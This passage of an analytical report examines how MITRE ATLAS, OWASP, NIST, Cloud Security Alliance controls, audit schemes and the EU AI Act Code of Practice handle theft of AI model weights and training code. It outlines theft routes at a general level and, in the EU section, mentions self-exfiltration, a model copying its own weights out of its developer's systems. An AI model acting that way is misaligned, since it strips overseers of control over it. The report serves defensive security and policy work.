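or 4 gigabytes. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 250 times as much. At 10 megabits a second, the answers would take less than an hour to send and the weights more than nine days, so a traffic limit that delays the intruder would hardly affect the imitator. A cap on the number of questions per customer does the opposite. It slows the imitator but not the intruder, who never asks the model anything.

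Side-channel attacks, which OWASP includes in *4. Runtime conventional security threats*, fall in between. The attacker measures such things as a model's response times or its chips' power consumption. These measurements can reveal parts of the model's structure and sometimes particular weights.

OWASP's AI Exchange, which is separate from OWASP's better-known top-ten list, uses "model exfiltration" to mean stealing a model through normal use, and "direct" model leak to mean breaking in and taking the parameters. MITRE uses exfiltration for both. If an incident report mentions only "model exfiltration", readers can't be sure whether anyone has a copy of the weights.

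### Stolen keys in ATT&CK and stolen models in ATLAS

ATT&CK divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways the attacker pursues them. Version 20, current since 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). This version also added some techniques that involve AI.

ATT&CK devotes a tactic, Credential Access, to credential theft. ATLAS has adopted it, along with 13 other ATT&CK tactics, and added two about AI models. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) explains that legitimate credentials can give attackers access to systems, make them harder to detect and let them create more accounts. ATLAS therefore records a stolen key as a means to something else, which fits how intruders used keys in the Fireworks breaches.

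The imagined theft fits into ATLAS as follows. MITRE gives techniques a maturity label, but not tactics.

| What happens | ATLAS entry | Type | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder steals the key | Credential Access | Tactic | None |
| The intruder logs in | Initial Access | Tactic | None |
| The intruder gathers the weights | AI Artifact Collection | Technique | Realized |
| The intruder copies the files out | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Technique | Realized |
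| The intruder studies the model offline | Full AI Model Access | Technique | Demonstrated |
| The developer loses exclusive use of the model | AI Intellectual Property Theft | Technique, listed under External Harms | Realized |

The labels describe how much evidence there is that a technique works. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "Feasible" technique has worked in research. "Realized" is the highest label, for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, and "Demonstrated" is between the two.

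Weight theft appears in ATLAS both as a technique and as a harm. The technique, Exfiltration via Cyber Means, has a very short description that refers readers to ATT&CK for details. This makes sense because an intruder with a stolen key copies a model in much the same way as they would copy a payroll file. Model extraction has its own entry, also labelled Realized.

The harm entry, AI Intellectual Property Theft, covers stolen training data, copied models and models reconstructed through queries. One case of any of these could justify its Realized label, so the label is not evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model.

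Training code has no clear place in ATLAS. MITRE defines AI artifacts as including models, datasets and data produced by interacting with a model. That wording doesn't rule out code, and MITRE lists software repositories among the common targets of attackers gathering material. But the entry that explicitly mentions the software used to train models, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, covers material that attackers find in public sources. For the private repository in the example, an investigator would have to rely on the exfiltration entry's catch-all, "other information relevant to their goals". Design documents like the ones Ding copied fit better, because ATLAS has an entry for data taken from internal document systems.

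MITRE describes the harm from a stolen model almost entirely as the owner's loss. Its intellectual property entry refers to "economic harm to the victim organization" and explains that the thief can use a paid service without paying. The entry would describe the theft of a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon in the same way, as unpaid use of a service.

ATLAS also covers harm to other people through Societal Harm, a type of External Harms. MITRE's example is exposing children to vulgar content. MITRE defines External Harms as the result of attackers abusing their access to a victim's system. A thief who runs a stolen copy on their own chips no longer needs that access, so misuse of a stolen model counts as Societal Harm only if the definition is read loosely.

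The emphasis on property dates from the project's early days. *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* (Eidson), an article announcing the catalogue's current name, describes AI systems as "valuable intellectual property, vulnerable to theft and illegal redistribution". This view was natural when few models could do much damage in the wrong hands. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, has a page for the same harm, *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, but MITRE has not yet linked it to the files or systems that a company would need to defend.

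### The removal of "Model Theft" from OWASP's top ten

OWASP published the first edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2023, with Model Theft as number ten. The entry covered both kinds of theft. Its first example was an attacker who exploits a weakness in a company's infrastructure to get into its model repository. Another was a disgruntled employee who leaks a model or "related artifacts". The imagined intruder would have fitted this entry well, at least for the theft of the weights.

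OWASP listed the possible damage as lost money and reputation, a weaker competitive position, unauthorised use of the model and access to sensitive information inside it. "Unauthorized usage" could cover someone using the model to harm others, but OWASP's examples concerned a competing service, the extraction of sensitive information and attacks prepared on the stolen copy. Training code had no entry of its own, though it could count as a related artifact.

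The 2025 edition of OWASP's list had no Model Theft entry. Its tenth item, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let people make excessive use of a model. Most of the attacks it describes overload a service or run up its bill. It also includes side-channel attacks and model extraction, which uses a model's answers to train a functional equivalent, but it omits the break-in and the disgruntled employee described in the earlier Model Theft entry.

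OWASP comes closest to giving a reason at the start of the new entry, where it writes that attacks meant to disrupt a service, drain its owner's money or clone a model's behaviour "all depend on a common class of security vulnerability". This is true of cloning through queries, since someone who can send unlimited queries can overload a service, run up its costs or collect answers for training. But the claim doesn't apply to copying the weights, because an intruder with access to the file can do that without sending any queries.

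The change looks more like a side effect of this grouping than a decision that weight theft no longer mattered. OWASP kept strict access controls for model repositories and training environments among the new entry's 15 recommended measures, even though none of the attacks it now lists involves breaking into either. The entry also cites RAND's study of weight security.

OWASP had a reasonable case for giving file theft less prominence. Its list has only ten places and is for people who build applications on language models. Many of them rent the model from another company and never hold its weights, so they are much more likely to suffer from prompt injection, in which someone adds instructions to the model's input that its developer did not intend. But some application companies train their own versions of open-weight models, as Fireworks' customers did, and those weights can be stolen.

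The third edition, published in August 2026, still has no separate entry for model theft, according to the list in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* describes the entry's new focus as unequal costs and the drain on resources from models that reason at length, which is even further from the copying of model files.

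For this edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. More evidence should improve the ranking of common attacks, but it can't help much in ranking thefts that nobody notices or reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stayed first despite relatively few recorded incidents. OWASP evidently did not rank risks by incident counts alone, so its experts could have made the same kind of exception for weight theft.

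The changes also left some confusing references. RAND's guide *Securing the AI Lifecycle* still matches restrictions on access to weights with "LLM10: Model Theft". LLM10 meant Unbounded Consumption in the 2025 edition, and in the 2026 edition it means Improper Output Handling, the failure to check a model's answers before other software uses them. A company that looks up LLM10 in the current list will find nothing about protecting weights.

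### OWASP's entry for training code

OWASP's AI Exchange covers the imagined theft much better than OWASP's top ten does. It has separate entries for weights stolen during development and weights stolen from a live system. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* also has an entry called "Source code/configuration leak", which covers code and settings used to prepare data and train a model. This is the clearest entry for training code in any of these catalogues. It covers the intruder's copy of the repository, but would not cover a method that an engineer remembers.

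The only harm OWASP lists for stolen training code is a breach of the model's intellectual property. For stolen weights, it adds that a thief can experiment on the copy without the owner's usage limits, access controls or monitoring. OWASP's concern here is that someone could extract data from the copy or use it to find inputs that also work against the original. This is close to the danger that a model without most of its safeguards poses to the public, but OWASP does not discuss someone asking the stolen model for help with a weapon.

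The AI Exchange also sensibly excludes models that are already public from this threat, because nobody needs to steal them. By that rule, only the private adjustments that Fireworks' customers had made would count as a loss.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning

NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is meant to provide a common language for later standards and practical guides. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life and the attacker's goals, among other things, according to HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations*. Model extraction is one of the threats, alongside poisoned training data and manipulated inputs.

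In machine learning research, model extraction normally means reconstructing a model through queries. An intruder who copies the weight file without querying the model probably falls outside the term. In slides about the taxonomy, Vassilev describes adversarial risk as deliberate attempts to disrupt, evade, compromise or misuse the operation of a model or its output. Copying the weight file doesn't change how the original model operates.

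Training code fits poorly in a taxonomy of attacks on models for the same reason. Vassilev's slides refer to a separate NIST control document for secure software development, and the theft of a code repository seems to belong there instead.

This division of work is reasonable, because researchers who study weaknesses specific to machine learning have little to add about stolen passwords and poorly protected folders. But it can leave weight theft neglected, because people who study attacks on AI may see it as ordinary data theft, while a general security team may see the weights as just a large file and not realise what someone could do with them.

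HSToday summarises the harms in the taxonomy as damage to the confidentiality, integrity or performance of AI systems. Such damage harms the system and, through it, the owner. Vassilev's description also includes "misuse", and people who misuse a model may well be trying to hurt somebody other than its owner. But misuse is something people do with a model, and the theft of a copy is a separate event that may happen months earlier.

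### Whether a catalogue needs to weigh consequences

MITRE and NIST could fairly answer that a catalogue of techniques doesn't need to rank consequences. An intruder may use the same method to copy a canteen menu or missile plans, and blocking it protects both. The consequences depend on what the victim had, which the people writing the catalogue cannot know. If MITRE listed a separate technique for every valuable kind of file, ATT&CK would soon be too long to use.

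This is a good reason for ATT&CK to treat weights like any other data, and it largely excuses NIST too. It is a weaker excuse for OWASP's top ten, which ranks risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reported that the 2025 edition put them "in order of criticality", and it is hard to judge how critical a risk is without considering how bad the result would be.

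MITRE chose to include harms as well as techniques in ATLAS, and it distinguishes financial harm from harm to users and to society. But it connects model theft only to the owner's intellectual property. MITRE could correct this without ranking anything, by adding to the entry that a stolen model may also endanger people outside the company and by naming training code among the things thieves take.

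Such wording can affect how a company responds to a break-in. The AI Exchange gives the example of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent pieces of text so that software can search them. Researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes recover much of the text from stolen embeddings, but companies often rate their loss as minor because the original documents remain encrypted elsewhere. If the text can be recovered, the company should treat the documents as exposed and may have to reconsider whether it must notify anyone under data protection law. A security team that knows weights only as intellectual property could make a similar mistake by calling its lawyers about the lost property without asking what the stolen model could help someone do.

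This probably matters little for the leading AI developers, whose safety policies already treat weight theft as a danger to the public. It matters more for cloud providers and smaller companies that hold valuable models but have no such policy, because a general catalogue may be the only description of model theft their security teams consult.

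## How cloud and supply-chain security frameworks protect weights and code

A control framework lists what an organisation should do about the attacks described in a threat catalogue, in terms that an auditor can check. For example, MITRE's ATLAS, a threat catalogue, has an entry for intruders who copy files out of a company's network. A matching control would require the company to limit who can read those files. An auditor would then compare the company's list of authorised people with the permissions set on its systems.

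MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* recommends controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's large collection of security controls, to counter AI threats. It also discusses the risks that remain once those controls are in place.

Control frameworks probably influence spending more than catalogues do, because customers may refuse to buy from a supplier that fails an audit. A measure that protects weights but appears in no framework competes for funding with measures that auditors will check.

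### Who secures a customer's weights

Cloud providers usually divide security duties with their customers. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates one customer's machines from another's, while the customer secures its own accounts, settings and data. On a plain rented machine, model weights count as the customer's data, so the customer decides who can read them.

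AI services add more companies to this arrangement. According to Tripwire, the AI Controls Matrix, a framework from the nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), divides responsibility for its controls among cloud providers, model providers, application providers and "orchestrated service providers". The last group operates between the others, roughly where Fireworks does.

Suppose a company uploads its own fine-tuned model to such a platform, which stores it on machines rented from a cloud provider. Responsibility for a theft then depends on how the thief got in.

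| How the thief reaches the weights | Who should have prevented it | What the model's owner could have done |
|---|---|---|
| With the owner's stolen key | The owner | Protected the key and replaced it quickly |
| With the platform's internal credentials | The platform | Little, beyond choosing a careful platform |
| Through the cloud provider's own systems | The cloud provider, and perhaps the platform | Little, unless the platform offered encryption that the cloud provider could not undo |

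The owner loses its model in all three cases, whoever was at fault. In the last case, the owner may not have a contract with the company that failed. The second Fireworks breach, which came through an outside cloud provider, put customers in roughly this position.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommends that customers read their provider's audit report, look for gaps that matter to them, and record where the provider's duties end and their own begin. Customers should also evaluate the other companies their provider relies on. The advice is sensible, but a small customer has little power to make a large provider fix a gap. The independent assessments behind these reports are also required only once a year, and a provider that is short of chips may start renting from a new cloud between assessments.

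### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. It has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Each control has a short specification of what a company must do and longer guidelines on how to do it. CSA's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives auditors procedures for checking the implementation.

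Bregkou's release announcement, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), singles out the Model Security domain, which seems the natural place for a rule against copying weights. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) sets out the domain's controls, MDS-01 to MDS-13.

| Controls | What they require | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 | Securing the training pipeline | Intruders in the pipeline |
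| MDS-02 and MDS-13 | Scanning model files and using safe file formats | Malicious code hidden in a model |
| MDS-03 to MDS-05 | Describing the model and keeping the description accurate | Users who misunderstand the model |
| MDS-06 and MDS-07 | Testing and strengthening the model against attacks | Inputs designed to manipulate it |
| MDS-08 and MDS-09 | Checking and signing model files | Altered or substituted models |
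| MDS-10 and MDS-11 | Monitoring performance and preparing for failures | Worsening answers and outages |
| MDS-12 | Assessing the risks of open models | Flaws in somebody else's model |

None of these 13 specifications mentions theft or requires anyone to keep weights secret. A company could satisfy their wording while letting every employee copy its best model, though it would then probably fail the matrix's general access rules, which are in another domain and cover weights along with other files. CSA does recognize model theft as a threat, and Tripwire lists it among the nine threat categories that CSA uses to sort its controls. But an auditor has to work out which general rules protect the weights and how strictly to apply them.

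Training code gets more explicit protection. In the guidance for MDS-01, CSA tells model providers to limit access to the "training pipeline code repository" and to restrict who can "view, modify, or deploy the code". The word "view" covers someone like Ding, who read and copied files without changing them. However, this guidance is not part of the specification, which requires only that the provider secure the pipeline, so an auditor could accept some other arrangement. RAND's security levels have the opposite emphasis, with detailed protections for weights and very few for code.

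CSA's AI Controls Matrix has separate domains for encryption keys and personal data. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which maps an earlier version, lists 21 controls for encryption and keys and 24 for data security and privacy. The content of the controls is more informative than their number, because one strict rule can protect more than ten vague ones. In version 1.1, CSA requires companies to log each encryption key's life cycle, and its guidance mentions creating, rotating and revoking keys. No similar rule could exist for weights, because their owner cannot revoke them.

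CSA's guidance on monitoring encryption says to encrypt training data, inputs and outputs, but doesn't mention model weights. The guidance that best fits a theft of weights is on physical access. It recommends matching building-entry records against computer logs and gives the example of "after-hours facility entry followed by large-scale data transfers", which could well be someone stealing a model.

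A more direct rule would not be hard to write. RAND's guide to securing AI systems treats weights as a separate category and recommends two measures, either of which an auditor could check in an afternoon: restricting access to weights by role, and encrypting them both in storage and in transit between machines.

### Google's framework and NIST's drafts

Google's Secure AI Framework addresses model theft more explicitly, listing model exfiltration in its map of AI risks. The suggested controls include limiting access to models and keeping an inventory of them. The map also covers the code used to build models, but mainly the risk that an attacker might tamper with it. Google first published the framework in June 2023 as voluntary guidance, and it does not certify companies against it.

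NIST is working on two documents about AI security. One, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as keeping stored data confidential, and the profile ranks each outcome's priority from 1 to 3 and adds advice about AI. NIST has since renamed the profile the Cyber SI Profile because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists it as still under review after public comments.

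The most relevant advice on weights in the draft by Megas and colleagues is that a model generally has "the same level of sensitivity as the data it was trained on" and any data it can access while running. This rule works well for a hospital that trains a small model on patient records, because a thief might extract the records from the model.

The rule works badly for a frontier model because the main danger from such a model is what it can do. If a developer trained one mostly on public web pages, a security team that followed the rule literally would treat the weights as about as sensitive as those pages and put its most valuable file in its lowest category. Elsewhere in the draft, Megas and colleagues note that AI systems will need new classifications, but they do not yet propose any.

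For stored data, cloud and supply-chain security frameworks recommend the encryption and backups that organisations already use for other software. They also recommend backing up tested model versions, clean training data and configuration files so that a company can recover from tampering. Backups do not undo a theft, though, and each additional copy of the weights is another that a thief might find.

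The profile mostly treats training code as something to protect from tampering. The draft tells organisations to track changes to hyperparameters as carefully as changes to software, because a small change can alter how a model behaves. It also recommends monitoring network traffic around the stores that hold models, but the stated purpose is to detect supply-chain attacks, which bring something harmful in. The same monitoring might catch weights being sent out if staff knew to look for it.

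Megas and colleagues give more specific advice on credentials. They want each AI system to have its own traceable identity and credentials, and give this the highest priority. For personal data, they refer organisations to NIST's Privacy Framework.

NIST's other project produces overlays, which are selections from Special Publication 800-53 adapted to a particular kind of system. A January outline (NIST, 2026) covers organisations that use predictive AI, for example to forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants.

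NIST's outline includes a Prevent Exfiltration control, which federal systems in the "moderate" security category do not normally have to meet. It covers "deployed model algorithms, data structures, and training data", which presumably includes weights. But NIST describes leaks that happen through use of the application, so the control addresses extracting information with queries more than copying files. The harm NIST mentions is that a thief could use the information to design better attacks on the model and on the privacy of its data.

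Two of the outline's assumptions would be wrong for a frontier developer. NIST suggests that the impact of exfiltration "may be lower during development and training activities" and that ordinary IT measures may prevent it at those stages. A model that predicts pump failures is probably worth little until someone uses it, but a frontier model may be most valuable just before release, when nobody else has anything similar. The code is also in constant use during training.

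NIST also assumes that the systems belong in the moderate category, which is for serious harm, though it plans to revisit this assumption. The US government's higher category, for severe or catastrophic harm, would include a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but not an applicant-screening tool.

A separate overlay for AI developers would be much more relevant. NIST intends it to build on an existing publication that identifies which parts of a model are critical for security. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights and configuration settings among the components the series will cover. NIST had planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but in late October its project page still had only the January outline. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

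### What signing a model proves

The supply-chain measures in these frameworks mostly address tampering with a model before it reaches its user, rather than theft. Model signing works in three steps.

1. The developer runs the model file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint.
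2. The developer signs the fingerprint with a private key and publishes the signature with a matching public key.
3. The recipient calculates the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

If an attacker changes a model, its fingerprint will almost certainly change and the check will fail. The chance that a random change leaves the fingerprint the same is about 1 in 2^256. But a thief's copy contains exactly the same numbers as the original, so its fingerprint matches and the check succeeds.

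Signing a model file does not limit who can read it. Anyone who checks the signature has to read the whole file first. A signature might even help a thief slightly, by letting a buyer confirm that the stolen model is genuine.

After a leak, a developer can use fingerprints to search hosting sites for matching files. This finds only exact copies, because quantising the model or merging it with another, as people did with earlier leaked models, changes its fingerprint.

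With build provenance, the system that builds a program or trains a model produces a signed record of the code, other inputs and machine it used. SLSA, a public specification that began at Google, defines levels by how hard this record is to forge. A company can use the record to check that nobody tampered with the training code between review and use. The record cannot reveal theft, however, because it stays accurate even if an employee copies the whole repository.

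MITRE's SAFE-AI report says that most organisations will get their models from others, with "little or no method of determining the risks" of running them. CSA requires companies to verify a model's signature whenever it changes hands or someone loads it from storage, and to recheck fingerprints at least once a year. A signature check would probably have exposed the altered copies of Claude Code that Cursor distributed, unless the attacker also had the signing key, but it would not have protected the archived source code that the same attacker took from Cursor.

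Software signing can help prevent some thefts indirectly. An intruder may need to plant altered software on a machine before reaching the weights, and a machine that runs only signed software would block that software. Signing would not stop an intruder who logs in with a valid key and uses the approved tools.

### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption protects weights against copying more directly. To read encrypted weights, a thief needs both the file, which is perhaps a terabyte, and the right key, which is typically 32 bytes long.

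| What the thief has | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| The encrypted weights only | Re-encrypt its own copy with a new key and destroy the old key |
| The key only | Change the key before the thief reaches the weights |
| Both | Nothing that affects the stolen copy |

The first row shows the closest an owner can come to cancelling stolen weights. This works only if no copy of the old key survives, including in backups. In the last row, changing the key doesn't help because the old key still opens the stolen file.

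Encryption in storage and in transit leaves weights unprotected while they are in use. A chip ordinarily cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them first, and a busy service keeps them decrypted for as long as it runs. Someone who controls the host machine could then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

The processor sets aside a protected area whose memory it encrypts with a key that never leaves the hardware. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software loaded into this area and signs a report. The model's owner, or a key server acting for the owner, checks the report against the approved software and releases the key to the weights only if they match. The machine then decrypts the weights inside the protected area. This process is called remote attestation. For a large model, the graphics chips and their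 connections need the same protection, because that is where most of the weights are.

This changes the division of duties in the cloud, because the owner of the weights no longer has to trust the provider's staff or the software that isolates customers from one another. If the provider's machine were hacked, the weights on it would have a good chance of staying secret. A developer could in principle run its training code this way too, as Gekker and colleagues propose.

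The protection has several limits. The approved software can read the weights, so an intruder may be able to extract them through a flaw in that software. Attestation confirms that the expected program is running but does not show that it is safe. An intruder with stolen administrator credentials might also add a malicious program to the approved list or get the key from the server that stores it. Someone who can query the model can still try to imitate it using its answers.

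The owner also has to trust the chipmaker's design. Attackers may learn something from timing or power use, and someone with physical access to a machine can attempt attacks that an online intruder cannot. The owner still depends on the cloud provider for physical security. Confidential computing therefore works better against a criminal who has broken into a provider's network than against a state that can get people into the data centre.

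### Whether SOC 2 and ISO 27001 already cover weights

Most companies that buy AI services don't examine any of this themselves. They ask whether the supplier has a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. Neither was designed for AI, but both are meant to protect sensitive information of any kind, and a company could reasonably argue that this includes weights.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses the risks there and chooses controls to reduce them. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, and the company has to justify any it leaves out. They include classifying information, restricting access to it and preventing data leaks. One control concerns access to source code, so ISO 27001 covers training code more explicitly than weights, which it never mentions.

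SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, including controls on who can log in and what they can reach. A report can also cover confidentiality, which requires the company to identify and protect its confidential information. In a Type II report, the more demanding version, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

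These schemes therefore do cover weights, as long as the company itself treats them as sensitive. Two developers with equally capable models could classify their weights differently. One might put them in its most secret category and let four people read them, while the other puts them in the same "internal" category as its sales presentations, which all 600 employees can open. Both could pass an audit by following their own rules consistently. An auditor might question the second company's judgement, but could not cite a line in either scheme that puts weights in the top category.

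Companies usually rank information by how much its loss would hurt them and, to a lesser extent, by their obligations to customers. They could therefore rank a model lower as it ages, even if it remains just as dangerous. They are less likely to rank personal data too low, because privacy laws require them to protect it regardless of its value to them.

The scope of the audit also matters, because a developer could have its customer-facing service certified but leave out the research cluster where it trains its next model. The certificate would be valid and might satisfy a customer who cared only about its own data. Anyone worried about the theft of weights would need to check which systems the auditor examined.

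Certification can be more specific. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security, has drafted an AI requirement to restrict access to models and links it to the Model Theft entry in OWASP's 2023 list. OWASP has since removed that entry, but the requirement does not depend on it. An auditor applying such a rule would at least have to ask where the models are and who can open them.

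Even then, the audit would mainly show whether a company has certain controls and follows them. It would not show which attackers those controls can stop, which RAND's security levels try to measure. An auditor would probably have passed the controls Google had when Ding began copying documents, yet his uploads went unnoticed for more than a year.

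## Model theft under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to secure them, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains in some detail how they can protect the weights from theft. A company seeking ISO 27001 certification, by contrast, can decide for itself how sensitive its model weights are.

### The security duty in Article 55

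The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a page on a website that publishes the law's text, quotes the definition from Article 3(65). A risk is systemic if:

- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- it has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
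- it can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build on its model to their customers.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such a model. But in a statement accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

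These rules would probably not cover NovelAI's image model or the unfinished models at Fireworks.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it does not mention theft.

Recital 115 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists "model theft" among the risks providers should consider, along with accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and unauthorised access. It adds that securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" could help. "Algorithms" is the closest the recital comes to mentioning training code. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties of their own.

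### Theft as a source of systemic risk

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments. The Code is a guide to demonstrating compliance with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

Under Commitment 6, signatories promise enough security to keep the systemic risks that "could arise from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level. This wording treats theft as a cause of systemic risk.

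The appendices support that reading. Appendix 1.4 lists four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks; and
- harmful manipulation of people.

The Code instead lists theft in Appendix 1.3 as a possible source of systemic risk, under the entry "vulnerability to model exfiltration (e.g. model leakage/theft)". Its glossary defines a source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or combined with others.

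The Code's list of four systemic risks is not complete. Signatories must also look for others, and the Code's examples of where to look include "economic security". A government might argue that the theft of a leading European model belongs there. To qualify, theft would need the three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2, which repeat the Act's definition. It would have difficulty meeting the first, that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Someone can steal a weak model in exactly the same way as a strong one, and only what the thief can do with the copy depends on those capabilities.

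Theft fits the Code's "contributing" characteristics much better. It is very hard to reverse, it can trigger other risks, and a small number of people can cause disproportionate damage with it. But these characteristics only help a signatory analyse a risk and can't make up for a missing essential characteristic.

Going by the text, theft of weights is a route to systemic risk rather than a systemic risk in itself. The exception is self-exfiltration, the Code's term for a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems without permission. The developer would already have lost some control over the model, so this kind of theft could be an instance of a specified risk as well as a source of others.

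Under this classification, a signatory doesn't have to assess theft separately, but it should consider theft when assessing each of the four specified risks. When assessing biological risk, for example, it should ask what a thief could do with a copy of the model that has no filters or monitoring. The owner's financial loss barely matters in this assessment. US trade secret law, under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, focuses more on the owner's loss than on what a thief could do with the model.

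### The exemption for models weaker than a public one

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. The Code gives no reason, but presumably a thief who steals such a model gains no dangerous capability that was not already freely available, so the theft adds little risk to the public. The developer may still lose a great deal of money, but the Code leaves the developer to protect its own financial interests.

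The exemption makes the commitment to protect a model temporary. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones, Commitment 6 will stop covering today's leading model within about a year, even if its developer still sells it.

Commitment 6's exemption for models "inferior" to an open one is sensible as long as they are inferior in every way that matters. But a model can be worse than an open one at mathematics and better at virology, and the Code does not explain how to compare them. Appendix 2 requires benchmark tests of both general abilities and the abilities relevant to each risk when a signatory wants to skip some assessments because its model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. Commitment 6 has no such requirement, so a developer could try to rely on a general ranking.

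A closed model whose safeguards run mostly on its developer's servers could be more dangerous to steal than an open model, even if the closed model is less capable overall.

The exemption does not depend on how the stronger model became public. If someone stole a frontier model and posted it online, other developers' weaker models would, on a literal reading, become exempt. The victim's own promise to protect the stolen model would probably end too, because it lasts only until the weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". The logic is the same, since guarding the original achieves little once everyone can have a copy.

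The exemption covers only the Code's security commitment. Article 55 has no such exception, so the developer of an exempt model must still legally provide adequate security if the model counts as having systemic risk, though the developer would presumably argue that very little security is adequate.

### Whom the protections should stop

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these external threats as operations comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months, with a budget of up to €1 million and major existing hacking infrastructure, but no prior access to the target. This roughly matches the crime syndicates in RAND's third class of attacker.

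The Code does not name foreign intelligence services. Signatories must add "other expected threat actors" based on their models' current and expected capabilities. A state would surely be an expected attacker for the most capable models, but the developer is the first to make that judgement.

Insider threats are harder to address. Examples in the Code's glossary include a senior member of the research team and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 protections have to stop. Anthropic may have other measures against them, but ASL-3 alone looks too narrow for the Code's definition.

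Appendix 4 lists the protections. A signatory can replace any of them with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

| Part of Appendix 4 | Objective | Some of the listed measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Keep intruders off the network | Multi-factor log-ins, email filters, software updates |
| 4.2 Unreleased parameters | Prevent copying of weights wherever they are | A register of every copy, encryption, confidential computing, guarded data centres |
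| 4.3 Interfaces | Limit what people and software can extract | Access reviews every six months, output limits, fewer people with direct access |
| 4.4 Insiders | Prevent theft or sabotage by staff and by models | Background checks, training, sandboxes that isolate a model |
| 4.5 Assurance | Check that the protections work | Red-teaming, bug bounties, integrity tests for staff, a team that responds to alerts |

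In the Code, "parameters" means weights. "Unreleased" parameters are most plausibly those the developer has not published, even if customers already use the model online. Otherwise, the protection would end when the model launched, which would contradict Commitment 6.

This is much more specific than the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, whose model security domain does not require weights to be kept secret. The register of copies is particularly useful because a developer can't protect copies it has lost track of. Other measures leave more room for judgement. The Code calls for confidential computing only "as appropriate", and for outside security reviews only if the developer lacks the expertise itself.

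Signatories must describe their security goal and protections to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They can withhold details only if national security law requires it. The AI Office should therefore see the weaknesses that Anthropic redacts from its public reports.

### Where training code is missing

Appendix 4 does not list training code as something to protect. The general measures in 4.1 protect code too, but the rules on registering copies, encryption and restricted access apply to weights. The background checks cover only people who might get access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control them. Someone with Ding's access to design documents but no access to weights could go unchecked.

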